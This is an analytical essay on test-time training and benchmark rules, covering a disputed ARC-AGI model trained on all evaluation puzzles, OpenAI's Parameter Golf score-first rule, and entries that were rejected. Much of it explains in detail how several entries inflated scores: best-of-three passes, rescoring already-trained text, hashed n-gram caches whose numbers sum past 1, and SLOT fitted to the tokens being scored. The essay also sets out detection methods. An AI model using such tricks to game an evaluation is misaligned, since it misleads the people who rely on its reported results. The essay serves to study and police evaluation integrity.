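In September a commenter called the method cheating, quoting ARC's rule that the test taker must not know what the test will be. Vakde replies that "test taker" here means the human designer. Vakde concedes that the wording is ambiguous, but ARC Prize has clearly accepted the procedure in practice. It ran HRM on the semi-private puzzles, knowing that HRM trains on all of them at once, and later gave TRM its first prize for papers, so it would be very odd to treat the same procedure as a violation when Vakde uses it.

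Whether the procedure is realistic is a separate question. In the post, Vakde calls it a "valid" criticism that test-time training traditionally handles one task at a time, but adds that the issue is nuanced. Someone who wants a new puzzle solved doesn't usually have 399 others of the same kind to solve. With only the public training puzzles and the new one, that person could not count on scoring 44%, and nobody has measured what the score would be.

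Another commenter suspected that adding unrelated or nonsensical puzzles to the evaluation set would make the model worse. This would be worth trying, because few-shot image classifiers turned out to depend heavily on the other images in the batch, and a model helped by the other puzzles in a test could also be hurt by them.

### What 67 cents buys

ARC Prize's leaderboard plots each system's score against its cost per puzzle, and in December Vakde placed the new model on that chart. Critics objected that the model's cost per puzzle spreads one training run over the whole test. On 400 puzzles, 67 cents comes to about a sixth of a cent each, but a user with a single puzzle would pay nearly the full 67 cents, because almost all the work is in the shared training. A language model's cost per puzzle is about the same whether it is given one puzzle or 400.

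Vakde answered that ARC Prize had calculated TRM's cost in the same way, and that the price of a language model's answers leaves out its pretraining, which costs vastly more than 67 cents. The post also proposes that ARC ban pretraining. Both points about cost are fair, but they show that the chart was already comparing different things, and adding another system didn't make it any better. Vakde came to much the same view, calling the comparison "apples to oranges". The 2026 charts show the total cost of training and answering, and include only HRM, TRM, CompressARC and similar systems.

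This is a sensible way to report the cost of joint adaptation, since it doesn't depend on how many puzzles the cost is divided among. The figure covers one run of the finished system, not the experiments that led to the design, which published training costs rarely include.

### Does the score hold on hidden puzzles?

The 44% score is on puzzles that anyone can download. *ARC-AGI 2025*, a review of the previous year's contest, says entrants are expected to test and improve their systems on the public evaluation set. Vakde did this, comparing versions of the model on the same 400 puzzles. Even if the model never trains on an answer, its designer can come to favour choices that happen to suit those puzzles. Scores on public sets are self-reported on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and the organisers say they can't vouch for them.

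The December chart made matters worse by placing a score from the public set among scores from hidden sets. Vakde admitted in the post that this was "shady" but defended it as a bet that the model would do even better on hidden puzzles. HRM's drop from 41% on the public set to 32% on the semi-private set suggests that the bet was optimistic.

Vakde, who writes on Hacker News as evilmathkid, replied there that overfitting is a fair concern and that the model performs "on par with TRM" on the private set. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the comparison was probably with TRM on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where McGovern's version had scored 6.67%, or 8 of 120 puzzles. ARC Prize used ARC-AGI-2 for the 2026 contest, and entrants can see only their semi-private scores until it ends.

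A score at that level is higher than the 1.67% that McGovern and a colleague got before turning to TRM. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* recounts how they spent about three months on that earlier attempt, getting language models to solve the puzzles by writing Python programs. The higher score is also close to the 7% that Vakde reports for ARC-AGI-2, but it can't confirm a score of 44% on ARC-AGI-1, which has easier puzzles. Only a run on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set could do that. Vakde also mentioned being tenth in the Kaggle contest at the time, but gave no score or details of the entry.

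### Arguing by exam

In much of the September discussion, people drew comparisons with students. These comparisons concern different parts of what a model can learn from, although they sound like rival descriptions of the same thing.

One critic recalled fellow students who prepared for exams by sharing copies of past ones. The copies had no answers, but occasionally one was the exam they were about to take. Those students had $x_1, \dots, x_n$, or something close to them, weeks before the test. The equivalent for an AI system is offline pretraining on the benchmark's questions or on imitations of them. Vakde agreed that this would be cheating, because it takes more time than the exam permits. The Kaggle contest allows 12 hours, and Vakde's model needs only 1.5 hours on one consumer GPU, or somewhat longer on the contest's machines. Vakde then applied the comparison to language models, arguing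 that they do well on ARC because their developers train them on many artificial ARC puzzles.

That works as a defence of the model, which does start each run untrained. It is a weaker defence of the 44% score, because Vakde could study the public puzzles for as long as necessary while designing the system, and no rule limited how many times the system could be tested.

Vakde first described the method as carrying a textbook into the exam and learning from it there. The textbook is the set of public training puzzles with their answers. The critic said that bringing a textbook would also be cheating, and Vakde replied that it depends on whether the exam is open-book. This disagreement hardly matters for ARC, because everyone may use the training puzzles, and they are not part of the test, so they add nothing to $I_j$. Some ordinary methods, such as nearest-neighbour classification, also use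 the whole training set at test time.

Before the critic objected to the textbook, Vakde had already offered a better version of the analogy: "You are born during the exam", with a training set and the questions, and must learn everything there. This correctly describes the starting weights $\theta_0$, which are random. But it gives little detail about "the questions", which include the demonstration pairs $S_1, \dots, S_n$ of every puzzle. The model studies all of these pairs before it answers any puzzle. A critic who thinks each puzzle should be a fresh test can still object to that while accepting the rest of the analogy.

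Students taking an exam can often see all the questions at once too. One commenter described reading the whole exam before starting, partly because some questions help with others. Vakde remembered doing the same, and learning from an easy problem how to approach a hard one. So using the other items' $S_k$ and $x_k$ is not obviously cheating, and an examiner who wanted to prevent it could hand out the questions one at a time. But skimming an exam for hints contributes much less to a student's preparation than joint training does to this model's.

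Someone else asked whether the model is told its result after each question and could then train on its graded answers, which would put earlier labels $y_k$ into $I_j$. Vakde explained that an ARC system submits all its answers together and the entrant gets back only a total score.

### What is the test a test of?

The most serious objection in September would apply even if the method was within the rules. A commenter argued that the model succeeds because of the dataset's size and makeup. ARC's designers could make only about a thousand puzzles, so they chose them carefully, and a small network can learn from all of them in an hour and a half. Outside the benchmark, nobody has gathered the relevant examples and left out the rest. A system that has to decide for itself which of its experiences bear on a new problem faces a much harder task, which this model never attempts. On this view, a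 high score gained this way is little evidence of general ability and mainly shows a weakness in the benchmark.

Vakde's own account of ARC lends this some support, since it lists as a merit that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles already appears in the training puzzles.

Vakde answered that the objection assumes the test is of a finished network, meaning an architecture with its weights. Vakde considers the weights "irrelevant" and thinks the training procedure should count as intelligent instead. That procedure is to choose a dataset that covers a task, train a network on it, and leave the network unfrozen when the test begins. This is easy on ARC because its data is small and well curated. A messier task might need so much data that the trained network would be close to a language model, but it could still be trained further on the test questions. Vakde offered this as an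 opinion without hard evidence, and did not claim to have built a general intelligence.

The answer fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as the ability to acquire skills efficiently. If ARC measures learning, it makes little sense to complain that the trained network can't write code or hold a conversation, since nobody would use it for that. Someone with a different task would run the procedure again on different data.

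But then the procedure has to work on different data, and part of it is specific to ARC. The three-coordinate positions show the network which cells are in the same place in different grids. This is very useful for ARC puzzles, and the score falls to 24% without it, but it is meaningless for most other problems. Making the rotated and recoloured copies also requires a human to know which changes leave a puzzle's rule intact. Vakde acknowledges this about the copies, hates having used them and hopes to remove them, but defends the positions because people who solve the puzzles can see where the cells are. ARC's organisers also did the first step, choosing a dataset that covers the task.

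ARC-AGI-2 is a modest test of how well the procedure carries over. The format is the same, so the coordinates and the copies still apply, and the model can still train on the new puzzles' demonstration pairs. Only the puzzles are harder, and the score drops from 44% to 7%.

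## OpenAI's Parameter Golf: score the text first, then train on it

An ARC entrant gets back only a total score, so the model can't train on graded answers during the test. A language model can, because each answer becomes part of its input after it makes a prediction. The evaluation program compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual token, which the model then uses to predict the one after it. In "the cat sat", "cat" is the label when the input is only "the", and then becomes part of the input for predicting "sat".

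In this kind of test, every token is first a label, and every token except the last then becomes an input. A ban on training on test labels is therefore too vague, and the rule has to specify when a model may learn from each token. In 2026 OpenAI's contest Parameter Golf used the score-first rule, under which a model may train on a piece of the test text only after the evaluation has graded its prediction of that piece. Unlike the image and ARC models, a Parameter Golf model does train on the answers, but training on an answer can't change the grade for predicting it.

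### The contest

OpenAI ran Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants competed to build the language model that best predicted a fixed validation text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The complete entry, called the artifact, included the model's compressed weights and the training code. It could take up at most 16,000,000 bytes, which limited how much knowledge it could store. Training could last up to 10 minutes on eight H100 data-centre GPUs. Evaluation, including any test-time training, had a separate 10-minute limit on the same hardware.

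Entrants could already read the evaluation text. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says they received the dataset, a baseline model and the evaluation scripts. ARC Prize can protect its hidden puzzles by not showing them to people, but Parameter Golf's rules had to govern what the submitted program did with the text.

More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions, most of them written with help from AI coding agents. Each was a numbered pull request (a proposed change to shared code) on GitHub, where anyone could read and build on it. OpenAI reran every entry on its main leaderboard before accepting the score.

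### Bits per byte

The score was in bits per byte (BPB), a language model's average prediction loss per byte of text. Lower is better. If $A$ is the artifact, $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens of the validation text and $B$ is its length in bytes, then

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid A, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum. One with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 adds 4 bits.

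The division by bytes matters because entrants could choose their own token vocabularies. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that each token covers about 2.4 bytes of the text with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, and about 3.7 bytes with one of 8,192. Longer tokens are harder to guess, but the text contains fewer of them, so a loss per token would have unfairly favoured small vocabularies.

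OpenAI's baseline, a nine-layer transformer, scored 1.2244 bits per byte. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so the baseline's predictions could in principle compress the text to about 15% of its original size. This score is equivalent to giving the correct bytes a geometric mean probability of about 43%.

### Why scoring first gives an honest total

The justification for the score-first rule is easiest to see if we take the talk of compression literally. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

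$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid A) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid A, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides turns the product into the sum in the BPB formula. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, can store the text in a file at most about two bits longer than that sum. The sum is therefore a code length, the size of a file from which someone with the artifact can recover the text.

Nothing in the chain rule requires the weights to stay the same from one token to the next. The program may compute each factor however it likes, gradient steps included, provided that it uses only $A$ and the earlier tokens and that its probabilities for all possible next tokens add up to 1. The person decompressing the file has the artifact too, and by the time they reach token $t$ they have recovered every token before it. They can repeat the same gradient steps and arrive at the same weights. (In practice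 they would need the same random seeds and exactly the same rounding.)

For example, suppose a language has eight words, the model initially gives each a probability of 1/8, and the text is "rain rain rain". After one gradient step on "rain", the model gives that word a probability of 1/4, and after a second step, 1/2.

| Word | Frozen model | Score each word, then train on it | Train on the whole text, then score |
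|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 3 bits | 3 bits | about 0 |
| rain | 3 bits | 2 bits | about 0 |
| rain | 3 bits | 1 bit | about 0 |
| Total | 9 bits | 6 bits | about 0 |

In the score-first column, the receiver starts with eight equally likely words, so the first three bits identify "rain". The receiver then takes the same gradient step on that word as the sender did, and both now give "rain" a probability of 1/4. The next two bits identify the second word. After another step, one bit identifies the third, so the receiver can recover the whole text from the six bits.

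In the last column the file is almost empty. To decode it, the receiver would need the trained weights, and to get those they would need the text they are trying to decode. Training on the text first would shrink any of the 512 possible three-word texts to almost nothing, and the receiver couldn't tell from an empty file which one was sent. The score of about 0 isn't a code length, because it leaves out the bits needed to send the trained weights.

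Learning under the score-first rule can also raise the total. Once "rain" has a probability of 1/4, the other seven words have only 3/4 between them. If that is split equally and the second word turns out to be "sun", it adds about 3.2 bits to the total, compared with 3 for the frozen model. Adaptation lowers the total, which the contest rewards, only if the earlier text is a good guide to the later text.

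The permitted information for token $t$ is everything from $x_1$ to $x_{t-1}$. A frozen model with a long enough context window could read all of that as ordinary input. So the rule allows only information that language modelling already supplies, just as per-item adaptation on an ARC puzzle uses only information that an ordinary prompt would contain.

The argument shows that the score is free of leaked answers, but the contest grades the weights together with the procedure that updates them. Someone who downloaded a winning entry and ran it without the training loop, leaving the weights fixed, would therefore get a somewhat worse score.

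### Compression and dynamic evaluation

Text compressors worked this way long before neural language models did. PPM, which John Cleary and Ian Witten published in 1984, counts which characters have followed each short string so far and uses the counts to predict the next character. It updates the counts after coding each character, and the decompressor keeps identical counts. PPM starts with no statistics about the language and learns them all from the file it is compressing. Some Parameter Golf entrants mixed PPM's predictions with those of their networks.

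Language-modelling researchers call the neural version dynamic evaluation. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues used it in 2010 with a recurrent network that kept training as it read the test text. Ben Krause and colleagues later developed the method further. In 2019 they reported that it lowered the loss of Transformer-XL, one of the best models of the time, from 0.99 to 0.94 bits per character on enwik8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text. In *Dynamic Evaluation*, Gwern tentatively suggests that the gains in some later studies matched those from making the model ten times larger.

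Gwern also points out that a large context window, the stretch of earlier text that a model can consult directly, serves a similar purpose to dynamic evaluation. A model with a large window may beat a dynamically evaluated one with a short window. *TTT-E2E* deliberately uses weight updates in place of a large window. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes a transformer with 3 billion parameters, built by Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues, that can look back over only a fixed number of recent tokens. It learns from the context by changing its weights while it runs, which keeps the time per token constant. Because such a model processes text partly by updating its weights, a blanket ban on updates would penalise its design while leaving other models free to use the same information.

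### Submission #77

The contest's first accepted example of test-time training came on its second day, from an entrant called samacqua. Submission #77 works through the validation text one document at a time:

1. Attach a fresh LoRA adapter, the small trainable addition to a frozen network that Akyürek and colleagues used on ARC.
2. Score the next chunk of the document and add its loss to the total.
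3. Train the adapter on that chunk.
4. Go on to the next chunk with the updated adapter, and repeat.
5. At the end of the document, throw the adapter away.

The tutorial *Test-Time Training* gives typical settings for such entries. A chunk has 256 tokens, and the adapters have 50,000 to 100,000 parameters, less than half a percent of the model. The weights don't change within a chunk, but the model still predicts each token from the ones before it.

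With chunks of that size, a document of 1,024 tokens splits into four. The model scores the first chunk with its original weights and the fourth after training on the other three. A document that fits into one chunk gains nothing, because the model trains on it only after scoring it. Web pages are often short, which limits how much the method can help.

The score-first rule doesn't require Samacqua's design choice to reset the adapter at the end of each document. A receiver who has decoded nine documents can train on all nine before decoding the tenth, and the total is still a code length. According to the tutorial, the reset helps because what an adapter learns from one document interferes with predicting the next. The reset also makes the entry closer to per-item adaptation, with each document as an item, so the order of the documents doesn't affect the score.

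Later entrants did carry learning across documents. Submission #1610, by romeerp, added what entrants called phased TTT, which also trains on earlier parts of the validation text. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe such methods as adapting the model to the whole evaluation text "before scoring", which would break the rule and make the score meaningless. But according to the official summary of #1610 on the final leaderboard, which CodeSOTA's *OpenAI Parameter Golf* reproduces, the training used "already-scored validation chunks".

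In its review of the contest, OpenAI singled out #77 as an entry that pushed the boundary between improving a model and choosing an evaluation strategy. It said such approaches were valid but needed careful review. Some other entries did train on text before scoring it, and OpenAI excluded them.

### How much the training gained

Submission #77 scored 1.1928, which is 0.0316 below the baseline, but not all of that improvement came from the training. The submission also changed how the evaluation divided the text, by handling each document separately, and the leaderboard score doesn't separate the two effects. On the same day, Matthew Li reached 1.1925 without any test-time training, by dividing the text differently. The baseline's evaluation cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had to predict the first tokens of each block with almost no context. Li used overlapping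 blocks and scored only the last 64 tokens of each, which gave every scored token at least 960 tokens of context.

McClendon (2026), in *Non-Record Submission*, measured the effect of test-time training alone. It lowered the same model's score from 1.1611 to 1.1446, an improvement of 0.0165. An earlier attempt by the same entrant, which trained the full network once on each chunk, had improved the score by only 0.0068. The better method trained several times on each chunk, kept the early layers frozen and used a simpler optimiser. The entry had unlimited compute, so it isn't certain that an improvement of that size was possible within the contest's limits.

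On stronger models the gains look smaller. The leaderboard gives some idea of their size, because entrants kept adding to one another's code:

| Date | Entry | BPB | Does its summary list test-time training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | OpenAI's baseline | 1.2244 | no |
| 19 March | #77 | 1.1928 | yes |
| 19 March | Li's overlapping blocks | 1.1925 | no |
| 22 March | signalrush's entry | 1.1228 | no |
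| 23 March | #549 | 1.1194 | yes |
| 5 April | #1394 | 1.0856 | no |
| 6 April | #1413 | 1.0828 | yes |
| 30 April | #2014 | 1.0576 | yes |
| 1 May | #2135 | 1.0565 | no |

Submission #549 added score-first training and two other changes to signalrush's model, which together lowered the score by 0.0034. Submission #1413 added score-first training to #1394 and adjusted its attention layers, which together lowered the score by 0.0028. Unless the other changes made the score worse, the training contributed no more than about 0.003 in either case. Between #549 and #1413, eight accepted entries in a row brought the score down from 1.1194 to 1.0856 without listing test-time training, and one of them had removed it.

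Learning across documents seems to have added even less. Submission #1610 scored 1.0728, against 1.0734 for the entry it built on, which trained on each document separately. On corrupted photographs, by contrast, most of the gain came from carrying learning over from one photograph to the next. A likely reason is that the photographs in a stream shared a kind of damage that was new to the network. The validation documents are a mixture of web pages from the same collection as the training data, so the model can learn little from the previous page that it couldn't have learned in training.

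Small gains still decided places near the top. Of the 19 best entries on the final leaderboard, 16 list test-time training in their summaries, and the other three may also use it because they build on earlier code. simonbissonnette had the best score before the deadline, 1.0576, using a version of score-first training adapted to short documents. OpenAI then accepted an entry by codemath3000, dated 1 May, under a grace policy. It averaged 1.0565 over three training runs, 13.7% below the baseline. Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf* names codemath3000 as the winner.

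Most of this improvement came from other techniques, such as storing the weights in fewer bits to make room for a larger model, or choosing better tokens. To estimate which techniques mattered, Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average scores of entries with and without each one. Across 1,430 submissions, those with score-first training were better by 0.143 on average, a huge difference for this contest. But the technique became popular late, when everything else had improved too. Among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10, those using either of the two most common kinds of test-time training did slightly worse on average than those without it.

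That doesn't prove the training was useless. Paudel and Sheshappanavar identified techniques by searching for keywords, and warn that their comparison can't separate a technique's effect from the effects of others usually used with it. When nearly every strong entry uses a method, the few that don't are a poor control group. McClendon's before-and-after measurement is better evidence that the method works, and the steps on the leaderboard are better evidence that it improved the best models by only a few thousandths of a bit per byte.

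## Parameter Golf entries rejected for learning from unscored text

Some Parameter Golf entrants reported much larger gains from learning during the test, with scores of 1.05, 0.82, 0.14 and 0.10, against a baseline of 1.2244. Their code was public, and most argued openly that they had followed the rules. The rules let a model train only on tokens "you've already evaluated your model on", but also said evaluation methods were unrestricted. Participants quoted both sentences in the discussions of himanshudongre's *Record* (2026) and Sarimsaljook's *Record* (2026), two of the disputed entries. (Titles that claimed a new best score began with "Record".) Neither sentence settles whether a program may go through the text twice or replace a token's score with a later one.

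### Four conditions for a valid score

By April many participants were checking entries against four conditions, which resouer's *Record* (2026), submission #1350, credits to a participant called NoesisGenesis:

1. The probabilities for token $t$ depend only on the artifact and the tokens before $t$.
2. Every token in the vocabulary gets a probability, and these add up to 1.
3. The program scores a token before it updates anything on that token.
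4. It goes through the text once, from left to right.

A score that meets all four requirements is a code length, which was the justification for the score-first rule. Requiring a single left-to-right pass is slightly stricter than necessary, since a receiver could also decode the documents in another order agreed beforehand. But this requirement is easy to check, and it rules out scoring text a second time.

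### Training on the text before scoring any of it

The clearest violation is to train a model on the whole validation text before scoring it on that text. Submission #152 did this in the contest's first week. Submission #1350 did it in April, although its description listed all four conditions as satisfied. Its program trained the model for six complete passes over the validation text before compressing the weights. resouer listed this step among the changes and estimated that it took 110 seconds and improved the score by 0.022.

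The conditions work only together with a ban on training the artifact on the validation text, which the contest had, as himanshudongre acknowledged when defending a different method. Read literally, the conditions alone would allow the step, because they let predictions depend on the artifact, and the six epochs changed the weights before they went into the artifact. But they would also let an entrant fill the artifact with a compressed copy of the text. By McClendon's count, the validation text is about 151 million bytes long. At 2 bits per byte, which a good general-purpose compressor can manage, a 16-million-byte artifact could hold 64 million of those bytes, so the program could predict over 40% of the text almost perfectly.

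A gain of 0.022 is small for training on the test, probably because the model is too small to memorise such a long text. Even compressed to 1.09 bits per byte, the text would take up about 20 million bytes, more than the whole artifact.

A commenter, ClassicLarry, found the problem by asking a coding agent whether anything in the script suggested the model was looking at the answers. The agent pointed to the six epochs. ClassicLarry added that every entry below 1.05 so far had contained something invalid that such an agent could catch immediately. resouer withdrew the entry the day after submitting it.

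### Keeping the best of three passes

Sarimsaljook's submission #573 made three passes through the text, each starting from a different place. Each pass followed the score-first rule, scoring every batch before training on it. This gave every token three losses, and the program kept the lowest. The result was 1.0523, 0.066 better than the best pending entry that used ordinary score-first training.

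Another participant, andrew-medrano, objected that an entrant must commit to a prediction before seeing its loss. Otherwise, an entrant could submit a separate prediction for every possible token and then keep the correct one. Sarimsaljook replied that each pass had fixed its probabilities before the program looked at the token, and that choosing among the passes "cant fabricate performance the model doesn't have".

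An example with two passes shows that it can. Suppose the next token must be 0 or 1, and the passes disagree:

| Next token | First pass | Second pass | Keep the better | Average the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Whichever token occurs, the program's score uses a probability of 0.9, for a loss of only 0.15 bits. But the probabilities used for the two outcomes add up to 1.8, so no valid prediction could achieve that loss in both cases. The low loss also doesn't require either pass to predict well. If the token is a fair coin flip, each pass alone loses 1.74 bits on average, while the best possible predictor loses 1 bit. A receiver decoding the token would need another bit to identify which pass to use, bringing the total to 1.15 bits, more than the loss from predicting 0.5 each time.

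With three passes, the credited probabilities can add up to as much as 3, so the score can understate the loss by up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits per token, or 0.66 BPB at 2.4 bytes per token. The three passes in #573 all started from the same trained model and presumably gave most tokens similar probabilities, so the real advantage was much smaller.

Sarimsaljook called the method "standard trajectory ensembling". But an ordinary ensemble averages the predictions before the token is known, as in the last column of the table, and that would have been legitimate. The other defence was that Li's overlapping blocks also process each token many times and count only one result. But the token's position determines which of Li's blocks counts, regardless of what the token is, whereas in #573 the choice depended on the token itself.

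The commenter rfgordan asked whether a pass could train on later text before it scored earlier text. Sarimsaljook said no, but added that each pass started at a different point in the text. A pass that starts in the middle and wraps around scores the opening after training on the text from the middle to the end. This breaks the left-to-right condition, but it is a lesser fault, because a single pass in rotated order would still give a code length.

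One of the organisers, valerio-oai, closed the entry and called the method "the same as training on the eval set". The effect is smaller than that comparison suggests, but the fault is of the same kind because the score depends on answers the program has already seen.

### Replacing early scores with later ones

minh-stakc's *Record* (2026), submission #642, was a simpler variant that appeared the next day. Like the accepted #77, it trained a small adapter on each document and discarded it afterwards. But it went through each document five times, rescored every chunk each time, and counted only the scores from the fifth pass. By then the adapter had already trained on the chunk it was predicting.

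This lowered the score from 1.1266 to 0.8173, an improvement nearly nineteen times as large as the one McClendon measured when a program scored each chunk only once. The entry followed the wording of the rule, because the program had "already evaluated" every token it trained on, but valerio-oai considered it "equivalent to training on test".

Submission #846, by himanshudongre, made two passes without changing the network's weights. It mixed the network's predictions with those of an n-gram cache, a table that records which tokens have followed each short sequence of tokens so far.

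On its first pass, the program scored the text in 63 chunks. The table started empty, and the loss fell from 1.15 BPB on the first chunk to 0.12 on the last. The program then rescored the first 15 chunks with the full table, which brought the overall score to 0.1434.

Another participant, MatoTeziTanka, pointed out that the full table contained counts from later text. It also contained the early chunks themselves, which is worse. Suppose the phrase "the ferry to Stromness leaves at nine" occurs only once, in the first chunk. On the first pass, the table has no information about what follows "Stromness leaves at". On the second pass, the only continuation it lists is "nine", which the program copied from the passage it is now predicting.

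himanshudongre argued that #846 differed from #573. The network stayed frozen, the second score replaced the first whether or not it was better, and a table of counts isn't a trained model. It was like re-reading the first chapter of a book after finishing the whole book. The point about replacement is correct, and it means that #846 didn't choose its scores in hindsight. But a table can store answers just as weights can. The comparison with a book works against the defence, since someone re-reading the first chapter can predict it mainly because they have read the first chapter.

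valerio-oai closed the entry, explaining that the second pass scores tokens "you've trained on in the first". himanshudongre had offered to report the first pass alone if the organisers ruled against the second. That would have saved the entry only briefly, because the organisers soon rejected this kind of table as well.

### The ban on hashed n-gram caches

RoyiRa's *Record* (2026), submission #880, made one pass, scored each token once and used only earlier text. Its caches still lowered the score from about 1.13 to 0.1003. RoyiRa attributed part of the drop to text that web pages repeat word for word, such as cookie banners and menus, which a table of past sequences can predict well.

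The program seems to have trained and scored in an acceptable order, but the numbers it scored were not probabilities. To save memory, such a cache stores counts rather than sequences. A formula called a hash function assigns each sequence to one of a few million buckets, and the program keeps one count per bucket. Unrelated sequences often share a bucket, and the program can't tell their counts apart.

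A participant called newjordan, who adopted the phrase cache from #880, gave a formula for combining the counts with the network's prediction. If $n_c$ is the count for the preceding context, $n_{cw}$ the count for that context followed by token $w$, and $p_\theta(w)$ the network's probability, then

$$p(w) = \frac{\min(n_{cw},\, n_c) + 2\,p_\theta(w)}{n_c + 2}.$$

With exact counts, this is a proper distribution, because the counts $n_{cw}$ add up to $n_c$ over all possible next tokens and the probabilities therefore add up to 1. With shared buckets, the probabilities can add up to far more than 1. Suppose $n_c$ is 8, and other sequences have put at least 8 counts into every bucket that the program might consult. Then every token in the vocabulary gets a probability of at least 0.8, and over 1,024 tokens these add up to at least 819. The program doesn't detect the error because it looks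 up only the token that actually comes next.

This example is plausible. With a vocabulary of 1,024, the validation text has about 63 million tokens, and each adds a count. RoyiRa's tables had 4 million buckets, so by the end the average bucket would hold about 15 counts. A cache that full would give a high probability to almost any token it looked up. This may explain part of the steep fall in loss that himanshudongre recorded from the first chunk to the last.

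In the ruling on #880, valerio-oai objected that hashed n-gram caches "do not renormalize correctly" and "look ahead to the target token to mix probabilities". This does not rule out a cache that calculates a probability for every token and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

The scores alone were reason for suspicion. OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026), the contest's list of open entries, includes a 27 March entry by himanalot that combined an n-gram cache with full rescoring and reported 0.00000035 BPB. If that were a code length, the 151-million-byte text would compress to about seven bytes.

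Nine days into the contest, anthonymaio published an article in the morning about reaching 0.9642 with an n-gram cache. By evening the organisers had "retroactively banned" the technique, according to anthonymaio's *Return to the Competition*. The official leaderboard had not changed since 19 March, anthonymaio adds, so nobody could tell where they stood.

The complaint about timing is fair, because some entrants were paying for their own computing and had read that evaluation methods were unrestricted. But a score in bits per byte is by definition the logarithm of a probability, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so numbers that added up to several hundred could never produce a valid score. The organisers can be blamed for saying so late and for not making the evaluation script check the sums.

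### Probabilities for bytes

The same fault came back in a less obvious form in April. Several entrants who mixed their networks with the text compressor PPM reported scores between 0.90 and 1.014. PPM predicts single bytes and the networks predicted tokens, so to combine them the entrants divided each token's log-probability equally among its bytes. For example, a two-byte token with a probability of 0.25 became two bytes with a probability of 0.5 each.

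*PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, by leon2k2k2k, one of these entrants, explains why the conversion fails and credits the argument to a participant called sharpobject. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. Two are two bytes long, start with "a" and have a probability of 0.25 each. The third is the single byte "b", with a probability of 0.5. The conversion gives "a" a probability of $\sqrt{0.25} + \sqrt{0.25} = 1$ as the next byte, and "b" still has 0.5, so the total is 1.5.

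The correct method adds up the probabilities of all tokens that start with a given byte, which gives 0.5 for "a" and 0.5 for "b". In leon2k2k2k's test of one model with both methods, the network alone scored 1.083. Adding PPM improved this to 1.032 with the equal division, but worsened it to 1.121 with the correct probabilities.

The token " today", which begins with a space, illustrates the false gain. The network gave the space a probability close to 1, and nearly all of its uncertainty was about the word that followed. Its true loss on the space was about 0.01 bits, but the equal division assigned the space 2.1 bits. PPM also gave the space a high probability, so it appeared to remove a loss that the network had never incurred.

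This casts some doubt on a finding by Paudel and Sheshappanavar. Among entries that scored below 1.10, they found that one kind of n-gram method was still associated with an improvement of 0.080, which they took as a sign that such methods help even a strong model. But to remove suspected leaks, they excluded only the 48 entries below 0.9. The remaining entries included the PPM mixtures and an n-gram cache like anthonymaio's, most of which had unverified scores. Some of the 0.080 may therefore come from invalid scoring. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also report that no verified entry scored below 1.0.

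### SLOT: fitting a correction to the tokens being scored

Paudel and Sheshappanavar count 242 submissions that mention SLOT, a method whose acronym participants expanded in several ways. The method looks harmless because it leaves all the network's weights unchanged. For each window of text, the program fits a small correction, uses it once and discards it.

In resouer's earlier *Record* (2026), submission #1229, the correction consists of 512 numbers that the program adds to the network's final internal features, and 1,024 numbers that raise or lower the score of each token in the vocabulary. The same correction $\delta$ applies throughout a window. If the program has to score the tokens from $s$ to $e$, it takes 16 gradient steps towards

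$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_{t=s}^{e} -\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}, \delta)$$

and then reports the same sum with $\delta^*$ in place of $\delta$. The tokens it trains on and the tokens it scores are identical. If "Stromness" occurs three times among them, the correction learns to make "Stromness" more likely, and the program gets the benefit even at the first occurrence. A receiver who had not yet decoded the word couldn't calculate that correction.

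Submission #1229 scored 0.9300, while the best accepted entry at the time had 1.1194. anthonymaio then found that more gradient steps improved the score, to 0.8637 with 24 steps, 0.7406 with 48, and 0.6633 in a single run with 64. AI models that anthonymaio consulted had predicted that the gains would level off after 24 to 32 steps. But the correction had 1,536 adjustable numbers for the 96 tokens it scored, or 16 per token, so it could keep fitting them more closely. anthonymaio did not submit the 64-step version, and wrote that at some point this kind of optimisation "becomes test-set memorization".

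### Changing one token to find a leak

The clearest evidence against SLOT came from a participant who was using it. andrewbaggio1, in *Non-record*, submission #1240, proposed a test that anyone can run:

1. Run the program and record the loss at every scored position.
2. Change one of the tokens to be scored.
3. Run the program again and see whether the losses at other positions have moved.

Changing a token must not affect the predictions at earlier positions, which should have been final before the program reached the change, but it may affect later predictions because the token is now part of their context. With SLOT, the earlier predictions changed in 100% of cases, against a baseline of exactly zero, according to MatoTeziTanka's summary in the discussion of resouer's entry. A second comparison found that SLOT gave a token a higher probability when that token was among those it trained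 on. andrewbaggio1 withdrew #1240 on 5 April, and #1229 was withdrawn by its author the same day.

The obvious fix is causal SLOT, which fits the correction only to tokens the program has already scored in earlier windows, then applies it to the new ones. This was the main idea of #1350, which also trained for six epochs on the validation text. resouer reported that causal SLOT improved the score from 1.0925 to 1.0046 and said it passed the token-change test. Another entrant, dexhunter, called the description the clearest account so far of why the method was legal.

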